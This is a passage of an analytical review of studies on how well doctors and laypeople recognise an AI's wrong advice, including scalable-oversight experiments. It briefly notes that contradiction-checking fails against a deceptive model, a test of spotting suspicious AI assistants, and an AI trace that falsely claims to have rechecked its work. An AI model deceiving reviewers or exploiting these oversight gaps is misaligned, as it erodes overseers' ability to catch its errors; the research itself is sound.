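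Because the reviewers were reluctant to revise, they gained little from the AI's correct outputs. On the scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the reviewers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and some of that improvement may have come from seeing the same videos a second time. Dong and colleagues suggest using a reviewer's disagreement as a signal for further review. A hospital that did this could use a doctor's doubts about an AI's answer even when she isn't sure enough to override it.

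### Reviewers who know that the model is usually right

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that would let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods on people who knew that the model was usually right. Participants did not have to be specialists in the subjects, which were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

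In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. They answered each question alone, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The participants were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time after the conversation. They would have reached 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

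Participants moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but further when it was right. On average, the odds they gave its answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong and, by our calculation, on about 82% of those it got right. They therefore agreed with about 82% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, which gives an all-case d′ of 0.6. Their unaided answers would give only about 0.25 if they did equally well on both kinds of question. Unlike the German dermatologists, they became better at keeping the AI's errors out of their final answers after seeing its advice, probably because they could question it.

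That improvement came partly from the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one earlier, so those participants were accepting good advice. Without these cases, d′ falls to about 0.4. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from its replies to several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

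Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's choice and did better when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher.

The second study allowed much more thorough checking. Its 106 participants were British freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI tools. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, but these didn't help. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them.

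On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even one that didn't settle the question.

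One Lojban question, for example, asked for the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Looking up those two words could settle which translation was better. But GPT-4 also suggested checking the phrase for "at the funeral", which was identical in both options. Confirming that phrase would have shown that GPT-4 could translate some Lojban, but it wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the options.

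A reviewer can reasonably become a little more confident when a check finds nothing wrong. Suppose a wrong answer makes ten claims, one of them false, and she checks three at random. She will miss the false one 70% of the time. If she was 75% sure of the answer beforehand, finding no error should make her about 81% sure. In the other 30% of cases she finds the error and her confidence drops to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 57%. The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, so they must have given too much weight to what they found.

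### Knowledge the model lacked

These results were less encouraging than those of an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Those participants weren't specialists either. They answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from a reading comprehension test.

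Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right if their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. The same was true in a replication. This suggests that much of participants' success came from answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. People can beat the model this way without being able to judge its arguments, as long as they know things it doesn't, but that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

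The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. People probably have longer conversations about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation also doesn't account for the success on reading comprehension. It does fit their first study, where they chose subjects that few participants would know and the advantage over the model disappeared.

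### Two answers instead of one

People may be more useful on questions where the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with laypeople who had experience evaluating AI output. On 952 varied questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, under a third of the model's errors, so people could correct little because they tended to struggle with the same questions as the model.

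The researchers showed another group the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This group was right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without this help and 37.7% for the model alone. Showing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

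Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of overreliance. But accuracy didn't fall where the model was wrong, and it isn't surprising that participants gained more when the first answer on the list was right. A clearer sign of overreliance is that they tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 do. If the same were true of diagnoses and legal opinions, an expert could keep catching an AI's errors long after it had become better than her at solving the problems.

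The second study by Recchia and colleagues allows a rough comparison between checking an AI answer and solving the question unaided. Ten participants researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had GPT-4's answer to check. With about 20 minutes of research per question, checking therefore gave non-specialists no advantage over solving. But the comparison group was tiny, and its scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people with AI answers, and two scored below 60%.

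Checking is easier when the reviewer can compare the answer with something the model didn't produce, and when that comparison settles the question. For example, a reviewer can multiply 83 by 97 or check a claim about a document against its text. Xu and colleagues found that the model's suggestions helped most when they made answers easier to verify, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis. On 16 questions about long texts, participants' accuracy rose from 35% to 54% when they saw the model's two answers. On 20 factual questions that required searching the internet, it rose only from 32% to 37%. These are very small samples.

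An AI can also point out an error that reviewers would not have noticed but can confirm. In one of the *EduPanel* videos, the narrator said that cells copy their DNA in the first stage of meiosis, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All twelve reviewers missed this error when they watched the video alone. Once the AI had flagged it, they could have confirmed it with a biology textbook.

Longer answers are harder to check. Suppose an answer is wrong if any of its steps is false, and a reviewer rejects it if she doubts any step. She catches 80% of false steps and wrongly doubts 2% of sound ones. With five steps, she accepts 90% of right answers and 18% of answers with one false step. Her d′, which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is 2.2. With fifty steps, she accepts only 36% of right answers and 7% of answers with one false step, and her d′ falls to 1.1. She judges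 each step as well as before, but with more steps she is more likely to wrongly doubt at least one.

Many expert answers can't be checked step by step. A doctor can confirm that a patient's fever, cough and blood tests fit the pneumonia a model suggested. But to know that no other diagnosis fits better, she has to think of the alternatives, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself. Every sentence in the model's answer may be true even if it leaves out the one finding that points to a blood clot in the lung.

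Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller parts and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped on the long texts but failed completely when the question was whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The model divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included deception among the parts. People could have checked every part correctly without finding out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

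Even someone who can solve a problem may not be able to spot a subtle mistake in another solution. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, although they could write a correct one from scratch. The study did not test human experts. People may also not try to find mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that users become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to corroborate.

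## Does discrimination fall as the AI's accuracy rises?

In the specialist studies described so far, people seem to get worse at judging an AI's advice as its accuracy rises relative to their own. The radiologists in the study by Pauling and colleagues were more accurate than their AI, and their d′ in disagreements with it was probably below 1.6. In disagreements, d′ was about 1.0 for qualified radiographers who matched their AI's accuracy, and 0.18 for the German dermatologists, who were 17 points less accurate than theirs.

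But these studies also differ in other ways, including how well the specialists read the images unaided, so they can't show that the AI's accuracy caused the drop. To show that, we need one measure applied to many datasets or, better, experiments that change only the AI.

### Ten datasets, one measure

Berger and colleagues applied the same measure to ten datasets with over 41,000 yes/no decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors made the decisions in four of the datasets, but only 150 of the people were doctors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

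| Task | People | Cases | AI accuracy | Cases the AI got wrong (approx.) | Person and AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 laypeople | 319 | 87% | 41 | 49% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 92 laypeople | 50 | 84% | 8 | 30% |
| Tone of book reviews | 91 laypeople | 50 | 84% | 8 | 22% |
| Skin cancer (Vodrahalli) | 20 dermatologists | 24 | 83% | 4 | 35% |
| Skin cancer (Chanda) | 109 clinicians | 196 | 80% | 39 | 33% |
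| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 endoscopists | 504 | 79% | 106 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 endoscopists | 504 | 79% | 106 | 25% |
| Deepfake videos | 304 laypeople | 54 | 78% | 12 | 42% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 271 laypeople | 1,983 | 67% | 654 | 38% |
| True and false headlines | 241 laypeople | 40 | 52% | 19 | 48% |

(The 79% for colonoscopy lies between the two figures given earlier, which depended on how one counts the AI's unclear answers.)

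Across the datasets, people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time, so they switched in the other 20%. That gives

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

and a threshold c of 0.63, a strong general reluctance to accept advice. The reluctance was costly, because the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements.

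The rearrest predictions supply well over half of the cases, so they may weigh heavily in the pooled figures. Averaging over people with different thresholds, as explained earlier, may have made d′ too low.

### A second person who hasn't seen the advice

Berger and colleagues propose a different way to use AI, called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by pairing up the answers that people in the datasets had given without AI.

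The method beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. The second person had to break the tie in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the datasets where the same people had answered with and without AI, the method's lead over AI advice was 8 points when the first person was among the least accurate third and 1.9 points when she was among the most accurate. If the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, everyone would have done slightly better with ordinary AI advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping senior staff for tie-breaking.

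Their model shows how the method works. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and all errors are independent, the share of right answers is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right and the tie-breaker sides with her, or only the AI is right and the tie-breaker sides with it. A tie-breaker who reads 80% of cases correctly therefore settles 80% of disagreements correctly, whichever side is wrong. The tie-breaker does as well as our radiologist who accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice (d′ = 1.68), although she has no special skill at judging advice.

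Real tie-breakers did much worse than that. They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. If we treat these percentages as acceptance rates, d′ is 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of the people who saw the advice. Tie-breakers of average ability (about 69% right, judging from the pooled figures) would have had a d′ of about 1.0 if errors had been independent, but shared difficulty made the real figure lower.

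Berger and colleagues say the method works because people can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and also take too little of it. Their figures mostly support the second reason. The tie-breakers' threshold was −0.31, far more favourable to the AI than the 0.63 of people who saw its advice. If the advised people had used the tie-breakers' threshold but kept their own d′ of 0.43, they would have closed about nine tenths of the gap between the two methods in disagreements. On these averages, someone who always took the AI's answer in disagreements would have done about as well as the tie-breakers.

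The method also stops helping once the AI is much more accurate than the readers. Two readers must agree to overrule the AI. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of one reader's opinion and 16 to 1 in favour of an opinion they share. An AI that is 94% accurate also has odds of about 16 to 1. A more accurate AI would do better alone than with two such readers able to overrule it. The limit would be lower if the readers tended to find the same cases difficult.

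### Is there a trend across the datasets?

Berger and colleagues found stark differences between datasets in how well people told right advice from wrong and how readily they accepted advice. They chart the datasets in order of accuracy gap but don't report that discrimination falls as the gap widens.

The fake hotel reviews have the widest stated gap in accuracy. People got 51% of them right, which is close to chance, and the AI got 87%. People discriminated poorly and were also reluctant to take advice. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the published scores imply that they accepted between 28% and 43% of its right advice when they disagreed with it. The tie-breakers accepted more of the right advice even though they were close to guessing, because guessing sides with the AI half the time.

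At the other end, people got 88% of the book reviews right and the AI got 84%. People's threshold was close to neutral. Berger and colleagues say people would have needed much better discrimination to match the tie-breaker method. That is a demanding standard, since a tie-breaker who is right 88% of the time has a d′ of 2.35 if errors are independent, so falling short of it doesn't mean that people's discrimination was poor.

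These two datasets fit the idea that people are worse at telling right advice from wrong when the AI is further ahead of them in accuracy. But people who can hardly recognise a fake review on their own have little basis for judging anyone's opinion of it. The acceptance rates in both datasets are also only estimates from comparing groups with and without advice.

The headline data are poor evidence of how people treat a weak AI. ChatGPT 3.5 responded that it was unsure for about 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues counted these answers as wrong, following the original study. Most of the "wrong advice" in the dataset was therefore a failure to give any advice. A reader who kept believing a true headline after such an answer would count as having resisted an error, which makes people look more discerning than they were.

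A better comparison is between people who had the same task and the same AI. Among such people, Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences between high and low performers in how they handled advice. The least accurate third would be expected to judge advice worst, because they are furthest behind the AI and also have the least skill. The finding therefore counts against the idea that being further behind an AI makes people worse at judging its advice. However, splitting each dataset into thirds leaves few disagreements in each group, so a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

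### When only the final score is known

Most experiments that compare a better AI with a worse one report how accurate people were with its help. That accuracy can rise with the AI's accuracy even if people can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Suppose someone with accuracy *h* gets advice from an AI with accuracy *a* and switches to its answer in a randomly chosen share *s* of their disagreements. Each switch gains her a right answer if only the AI was right and loses her one if only she was right. The share of all cases where only the AI was right, minus the share where only she was right, is *a* − *h*, so her accuracy changes by *s*(*a* − *h*) on average.

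If an AI is ten percentage points more accurate than an expert and she switches to its answer in a random half of their disagreements, she gains five points without any ability to tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is ten points less accurate, she loses five. Improving with a stronger AI is therefore not evidence of discrimination, whereas improving with a weaker one is, unless she would have improved on a second look anyway.

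A disappointing result with a stronger AI doesn't show that discrimination has fallen, either. The next table is for an expert who is right 80% of the time, correctly settles four in five disagreements however accurate the AI is, and makes errors independently of the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Expert with AI | Better of the two alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% | 80% | +6.4 |
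| 80% | 89.6% | 80% | +9.6 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 90% | +2.8 |
| 95% | 94.4% | 95% | −0.6 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 99% | −3.3 |

Her d′ is 1.68 in every row, but her help turns from a benefit into a cost.

This limits what we can learn from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. Berger and colleagues cite it to support the claim that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions, and add that it is still largely unknown when people and AI together outperform either alone. Both points concern joint performance, so even a large collection of such results, sorted by AI accuracy, could show the pattern in the table without anyone having become worse at recognising the AI's errors.

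### Experiments with better and worse AI

In the hiring experiment described earlier, recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with a weaker one. Radiologists did the opposite in an experiment by Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*. Twenty chest radiologists and ten residents read 120 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then split the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. In a second session, one group had a high-accuracy AI and the other a low-accuracy AI, and nobody knew there were two AIs.

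The readers' area under the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the better AI and stayed at 0.75 with the weaker one. Readers changed their answer to follow the better AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%) and the weaker one in 229 of 386 (59%).

Lee and colleagues conclude that a more accurate AI makes radiologists more susceptible to its suggestions. Bernstein and colleagues, who studied the effect of wrong AI results, had similarly presumed that radiologists would be more easily misled by an AI they saw as more accurate. But the higher rate of following the AI doesn't have to mean greater trust. Suppose the readers in both groups accepted 80% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones. They would follow the AI 67% of the time if it was right in 78% of disagreements, and 59% of the time if it was right in 65%. Two groups with the same threshold and the same d′ would then show this difference only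 because one received more right suggestions. We would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions to know whether this happened.

The readers with the weaker AI changed many answers without improving overall, which suggests that their good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. So these results show no sign that radiologists judged advice less well when the AI was better. One reason the recruiters' results differed may be that they, unlike the radiologists, knew how good their AI was and could decide to rely on it.

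Heliodoro Tejeda Lemus and Mark Steyvers, cognitive scientists at the University of California, Irvine, and their colleagues have run several experiments that vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, 132 people recruited online sorted 256 distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as oven, elephant and truck. Each person had help from one of three versions of the same neural network, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The AI's suggestion appeared beside the picture in three quarters of the trials, and participants learned the right answer after every trial.

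People did better with each of the three versions than without AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared their scores with an upper limit, the share of pictures that either the person or the AI would get right. Reaching that limit would require settling every disagreement correctly. People came close to it with each version, and the researchers conclude that participants showed no automation bias.

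That is good evidence that people can tell right advice from wrong when the AI is less accurate than they are. It is weaker evidence that they can do so with the most accurate version, because as an AI's score approaches the upper limit, anyone who copies it will score close to the limit too. With the two more accurate versions, participants' scores were fairly close to the AI's.

The task also made wrong advice unusually easy to recognise. Someone told that a blurred picture shows an oven may suddenly see the oven if there is one, but probably won't if the picture shows an elephant. The researchers point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and that the constant feedback taught participants how good the AI was. Radiologists rarely get such feedback.

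In a follow-up, *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, 135 people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their average accuracy rose from the first answer to the last with all three versions of the AI, including the one that was well below human level. By the rule above, random switching to that version's answers would have lowered their scores, so they must have been choosing which suggestions to take. The same improvement with the best version is much weaker evidence that they were choosing.

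People often see an AI's answer before forming their own, so *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) estimates how likely each person is to get each picture right alone, based on the person's general ability and the picture's difficulty. It then calculates how often the person must have switched to the AI's answer to explain their results with AI. For example, a person might get 60% of such pictures right alone, but 84% when the AI is right. Out of 100 pictures where the AI is right, she would have got 40 wrong alone and must have accepted the AI's advice on 24 of those, or 60%.

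They report that people used the advice quite effectively. But the model lets the chance of switching depend on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence, and which version of the AI the person has. It doesn't allow for the person seeing that a particular suggestion is wrong. The model is useful for studying when people rely on an AI, but it would miss part of their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

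### Doctors with a larger or smaller gap

Recent medical studies offer a few more comparisons, though they too report final performance. In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists used two AI models. With one, their accuracy rose from 86% to 88%. With the other, they gave more false alarms and their accuracy barely changed, from 85% to 84%. Because the same radiologists used both models, the models must account for at least part of the difference, but we can't tell from these scores whether one model's errors were harder to recognise or just more common.

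*Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* compared residents who were less accurate than the AI with residents who were more accurate. The AI was right 79% of the time. With its help, inexperienced residents improved from 72% to 76%, and experienced ones stayed at 82%. The inexperienced residents would have gained the same four points by switching to the AI's answer at random in 57% of disagreements. For the experienced residents, switching at random in half of disagreements would have lowered their accuracy by only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish reliably from no change in a study like this. So we can't tell which group judged the advice better.

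The inexperienced residents found more abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms on the knee conditions for which the AI was more reliable. Over all conditions, they found more abnormalities but raised more false alarms. Better advice clearly helped them, though again it may have done so without changing how well they told right advice from wrong.

Doctors also don't always defer to an AI that is much better than they are at finding a condition. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists checked children's X-rays for a condition in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. The AI found 81.7% of the cases and correctly cleared 81.7% of the other children. The radiologists found 49.7% of the cases alone and 47.6% with the AI, so they must have rejected at least 42% of its correct detections.

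With the AI's help, the three readers correctly cleared 93.0% of healthy children, up from 77.1% when reading alone, and they must have rejected at least 62% of the AI's false alarms. These figures are consistent with either modest discrimination or a general reluctance to report the condition. Most of the improvement came from one radiologist, who had raised many false alarms when reading alone. Three readers are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result shows that doctors don't automatically accept advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are.

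### Tasks, stated accuracy and incentives

People respond differently to AI advice on different tasks, even when its stated accuracy is the same. In an early version of their study, with laypeople rather than dermatologists, Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was 80% accurate in each of four tasks. People adjusted their answers after AI advice about 52% of the time when dating paintings and 54% when identifying cities, but only 34% when spotting sarcasm. Nearly four in five thought humans were better than AI at recognising sarcasm, while most thought AI was better at the other tasks. Researchers who compared a sarcasm AI with a more accurate city-recognition AI might therefore attribute to accuracy an effect that came from people's beliefs about the task.

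What people are told about an AI's accuracy can matter as much as the accuracy itself. In the data on fake hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues analysed, some people saw only the AI's verdict and others also saw a statement of its accuracy. The first group scored 6.7 points below the tie-breaker method and the second group 6.0 points above it, a difference of almost 13 points with the same AI and the same task. These people could hardly judge the reviews themselves, so most of the difference probably came from a lower threshold for accepting advice. An experiment that gives people a better AI and also tells them it is better changes both the AI's accuracy and what people believe about it.

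Incentives can have a similar effect. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 863 participants, AI advice lowered accuracy by about 17 points when nothing was at stake and by about 11 points when something was. The stakes made almost no difference to people without AI. They may have led people with AI to examine the advice more carefully, or only to trust it less. A study that pays online workers a flat fee could therefore get different results from one that tests doctors on their own specialty, even if the AI is equally accurate in both.

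### How much uncertainty rare errors add

Even an experiment that avoided all these problems would run short of errors. We can calculate how imprecise d′ becomes. Take again the expert who is right 80% of the time and settles four disagreements in five correctly, with a true d′ of 1.68. If a study contains *R* disagreements in which the AI is right and *W* in which it is wrong, the margin of error around her measured d′ (95% confidence) is about

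2.8 × √(1/*R* + 1/*W*)

The smaller group dominates this sum. Suppose she reads 1,000 cases with each AI, again with independent errors.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements, AI right | Disagreements, AI wrong | Likely range of measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 240 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| 95% | 190 | 40 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| 99% | 198 | 8 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

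With the 99% AI, a thousand readings are too few to distinguish a good judge of advice from a mediocre one. The formula is rough with only eight errors, but a more exact method wouldn't narrow the range much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point fall in d′ between a 90% AI and a 99% AI, researchers would need about 9,500 readings with each. The twelve German dermatologists judged only 100 photographs each.

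Sharing the readings among many experts doesn't give researchers more cases where the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues took the answers of 20 dermatologists from Vodrahalli's study. All 20 judged the same 24 lesions, and the AI was wrong about four, so their 80 decisions about wrong advice covered only four lesions. If one of those four happened to be easy to recognise, it would raise nearly everyone's d′, and another 20 dermatologists looking at the same photographs would produce the same inflated result.

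With less work, researchers could collect experts' unaided answers to a large archive of cases once, run several versions of an AI on the same cases, and show the experts only those where they and the AI disagreed. But if the researchers picked the cases so that the AI was wrong in half of them, the experts would soon notice that it was often wrong. They might then check its advice more carefully than they would if it erred once in a hundred cases.

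## What confidence scores, explanations and reading order do to discrimination

Few hospitals could run the thousands of readings needed to learn how an AI's accuracy affects the people who review its answers, but they can choose what a radiologist sees beside each answer and when she sees it. They might show the AI's confidence or its reasons, or withhold its advice when it is unsure. They might also have her record her own answer before she sees the AI's. Any of these could improve her ability to tell right advice from wrong (her d′), or only make her more or less willing to accept advice in general.

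### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong

An AI that is right 90% of the time and displays "90%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But the number is useless for finding the AI's errors, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies what this AI lacks, which is metacognitive sensitivity, or how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers by confidence, so improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

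The analysis applies signal detection theory to the AI's confidence scores. It converts the scores to log odds and treats those of right and wrong answers as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is *d*. An equivalent measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

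Suppose a person is right with probability *h* on every case and knows it, while the AI is right with probability *a*. She does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a chance of being right above *h*, and otherwise keeping her own. The share of right final answers is then

*h*[*a*Φ(*k*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*k* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*k*)]

where *k* = [logit(*h*) − logit(*a*)]/*d* − *d*/2

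The function Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of a bell curve below a point. Logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Φ(*k*) is the share of the AI's right answers that come with too little confidence for the expert to accept, and Φ(*k* + *d*) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first term counts the cases in which she keeps her own answer and is right. The second counts the right answers she accepts from the AI.

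She therefore accepts 1 − Φ(*k*) of right advice and 1 − Φ(*k* + *d*) of wrong advice. When we put these rates into the formula for d′, *k* cancels out and d′ equals *d*. So someone who judges advice only by the AI's confidence can tell right from wrong exactly as well as the confidence scores separate them. If those scores have an AUC of 0.88, she would match the radiologist whose d′ is 1.68 without looking at the X-ray a second time.

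Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people recruited online, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. In each of 100 trials, participants answered, rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, had a chance to revise, and then learned the right answer. The researchers assigned each person to one of five AIs that differed in accuracy and AUC. The expected scores below come from applying the formula to each group's unaided accuracy.

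| AI accuracy | AUC of AI's confidence | People alone | Expected with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the 55% AI in the last row did better than people with any of the first three AIs, which were 11 points more accurate. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion. A lower threshold for accepting advice can't explain it, because switching at random would have left their accuracy between 55% and 57%. These participants chose well when to accept advice, and they had the AI's confidence to guide them.

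The experiment favoured confidence scores more than most workplaces would, because the scores had a near-perfect AUC of 0.99 and a hundred rounds of immediate feedback taught people what they meant. The German dermatologists, who saw a fairly informative percentage on the screen but got far less feedback, hardly used it. Buyers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence. Among older open language models on a reading-comprehension test, accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate model usually had the more informative confidence.

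Inversions are possible for our radiologist too. If she is right 80% of the time, she could reach about 92% with an 85%-accurate AI whose AUC is 0.90, but only 90% with a 90%-accurate AI whose confidence is uninformative. Under the formula, she gets no such advantage when one AI is much more accurate than the other. Li and Steyvers point out that inversions never occur for a person who performs at chance, because that person should take the AI's answer however low its confidence.

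The gain from informative confidence also shrinks as the AI improves. With the AUC fixed at 0.90, the expert's d′ is 1.8 however accurate the AI is. If she used the AI's confidence perfectly, she would score 3.8 points higher than a 90% accurate AI, 1.3 points higher than a 95% accurate one and less than 0.1 points higher than a 99% accurate one.

### Zones of certainty on a mammogram

A research group that includes Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School presented a simpler display at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, which ended on 3 December 2026. It sorts the AI's mammogram readings into three zones. In one the AI's suspicion of cancer is reliable, in another its all-clear is reliable, and in the third the display tells radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*,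 reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with the zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. (The article's own summary gives 93% for the first figure.)

Readers seem to have used the system, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl says that "larger reader studies are needed". Hall doesn't say how many readers there were. The differences in specificity and overall AUC were not statistically significant. Still, the published negative predictive values (94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%) imply that readers cleared healthy women at least as often with the zones as without them, so the extra cancers they found didn't come just from recalling more women.

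That alone doesn't show that the readers discriminated better. If the AI was more accurate than they were, a "reliable" label could have improved their results just by leading them to follow the AI more often.

To use an AI's confidence well, a reader also has to know how reliable she is herself. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) measured calibration among the 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues as the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. That is large relative to the average gain, which was also only half a point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. But these are associations, and they concern final accuracy, not the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A radiologist who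 knows her limits may be better at choosing when to accept advice, or she may just be more willing to change her mind.

### Explanations

Physicians were more accurate with annotated X-rays in an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short case description and written advice. In some cases, a mark on the X-ray showed where the suggested condition was. The marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. The radiologists had less room to improve, and their 3.4% rise could be due to chance.

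All the advice in the experiment was right, so it could not measure how often people accept wrong advice. A mark that made every suggestion more convincing, true or false, would have produced the same gain. The researchers cite earlier work in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was incorrect. In the nursing experiment by Morey and colleagues, which included misleading predictions, annotations made no significant difference.

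Counting accepted advice has the same weakness. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that helps draw up hospital rotas, with and without explanations. Users' confidence was similar under both designs, at 5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale. Without explanations, the more confident users accepted clearly less advice. That looks like a difference in their threshold for accepting advice, but we can't tell whether they were right to refuse it unless we know which pieces of advice were good.

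In a different paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did separate the two. They studied procedural traces, which are written accounts of the steps an AI claims to have taken, and tested whether longer traces make reviewers gullible. The reviewers were five language models rather than people, and each judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. The recommended restaurant either met all the user's requirements or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the evidence always included a customer review that showed the failure. The reviewers saw anything from no trace to a detailed one that falsely claimed the AI had rechecked the failed requirement.

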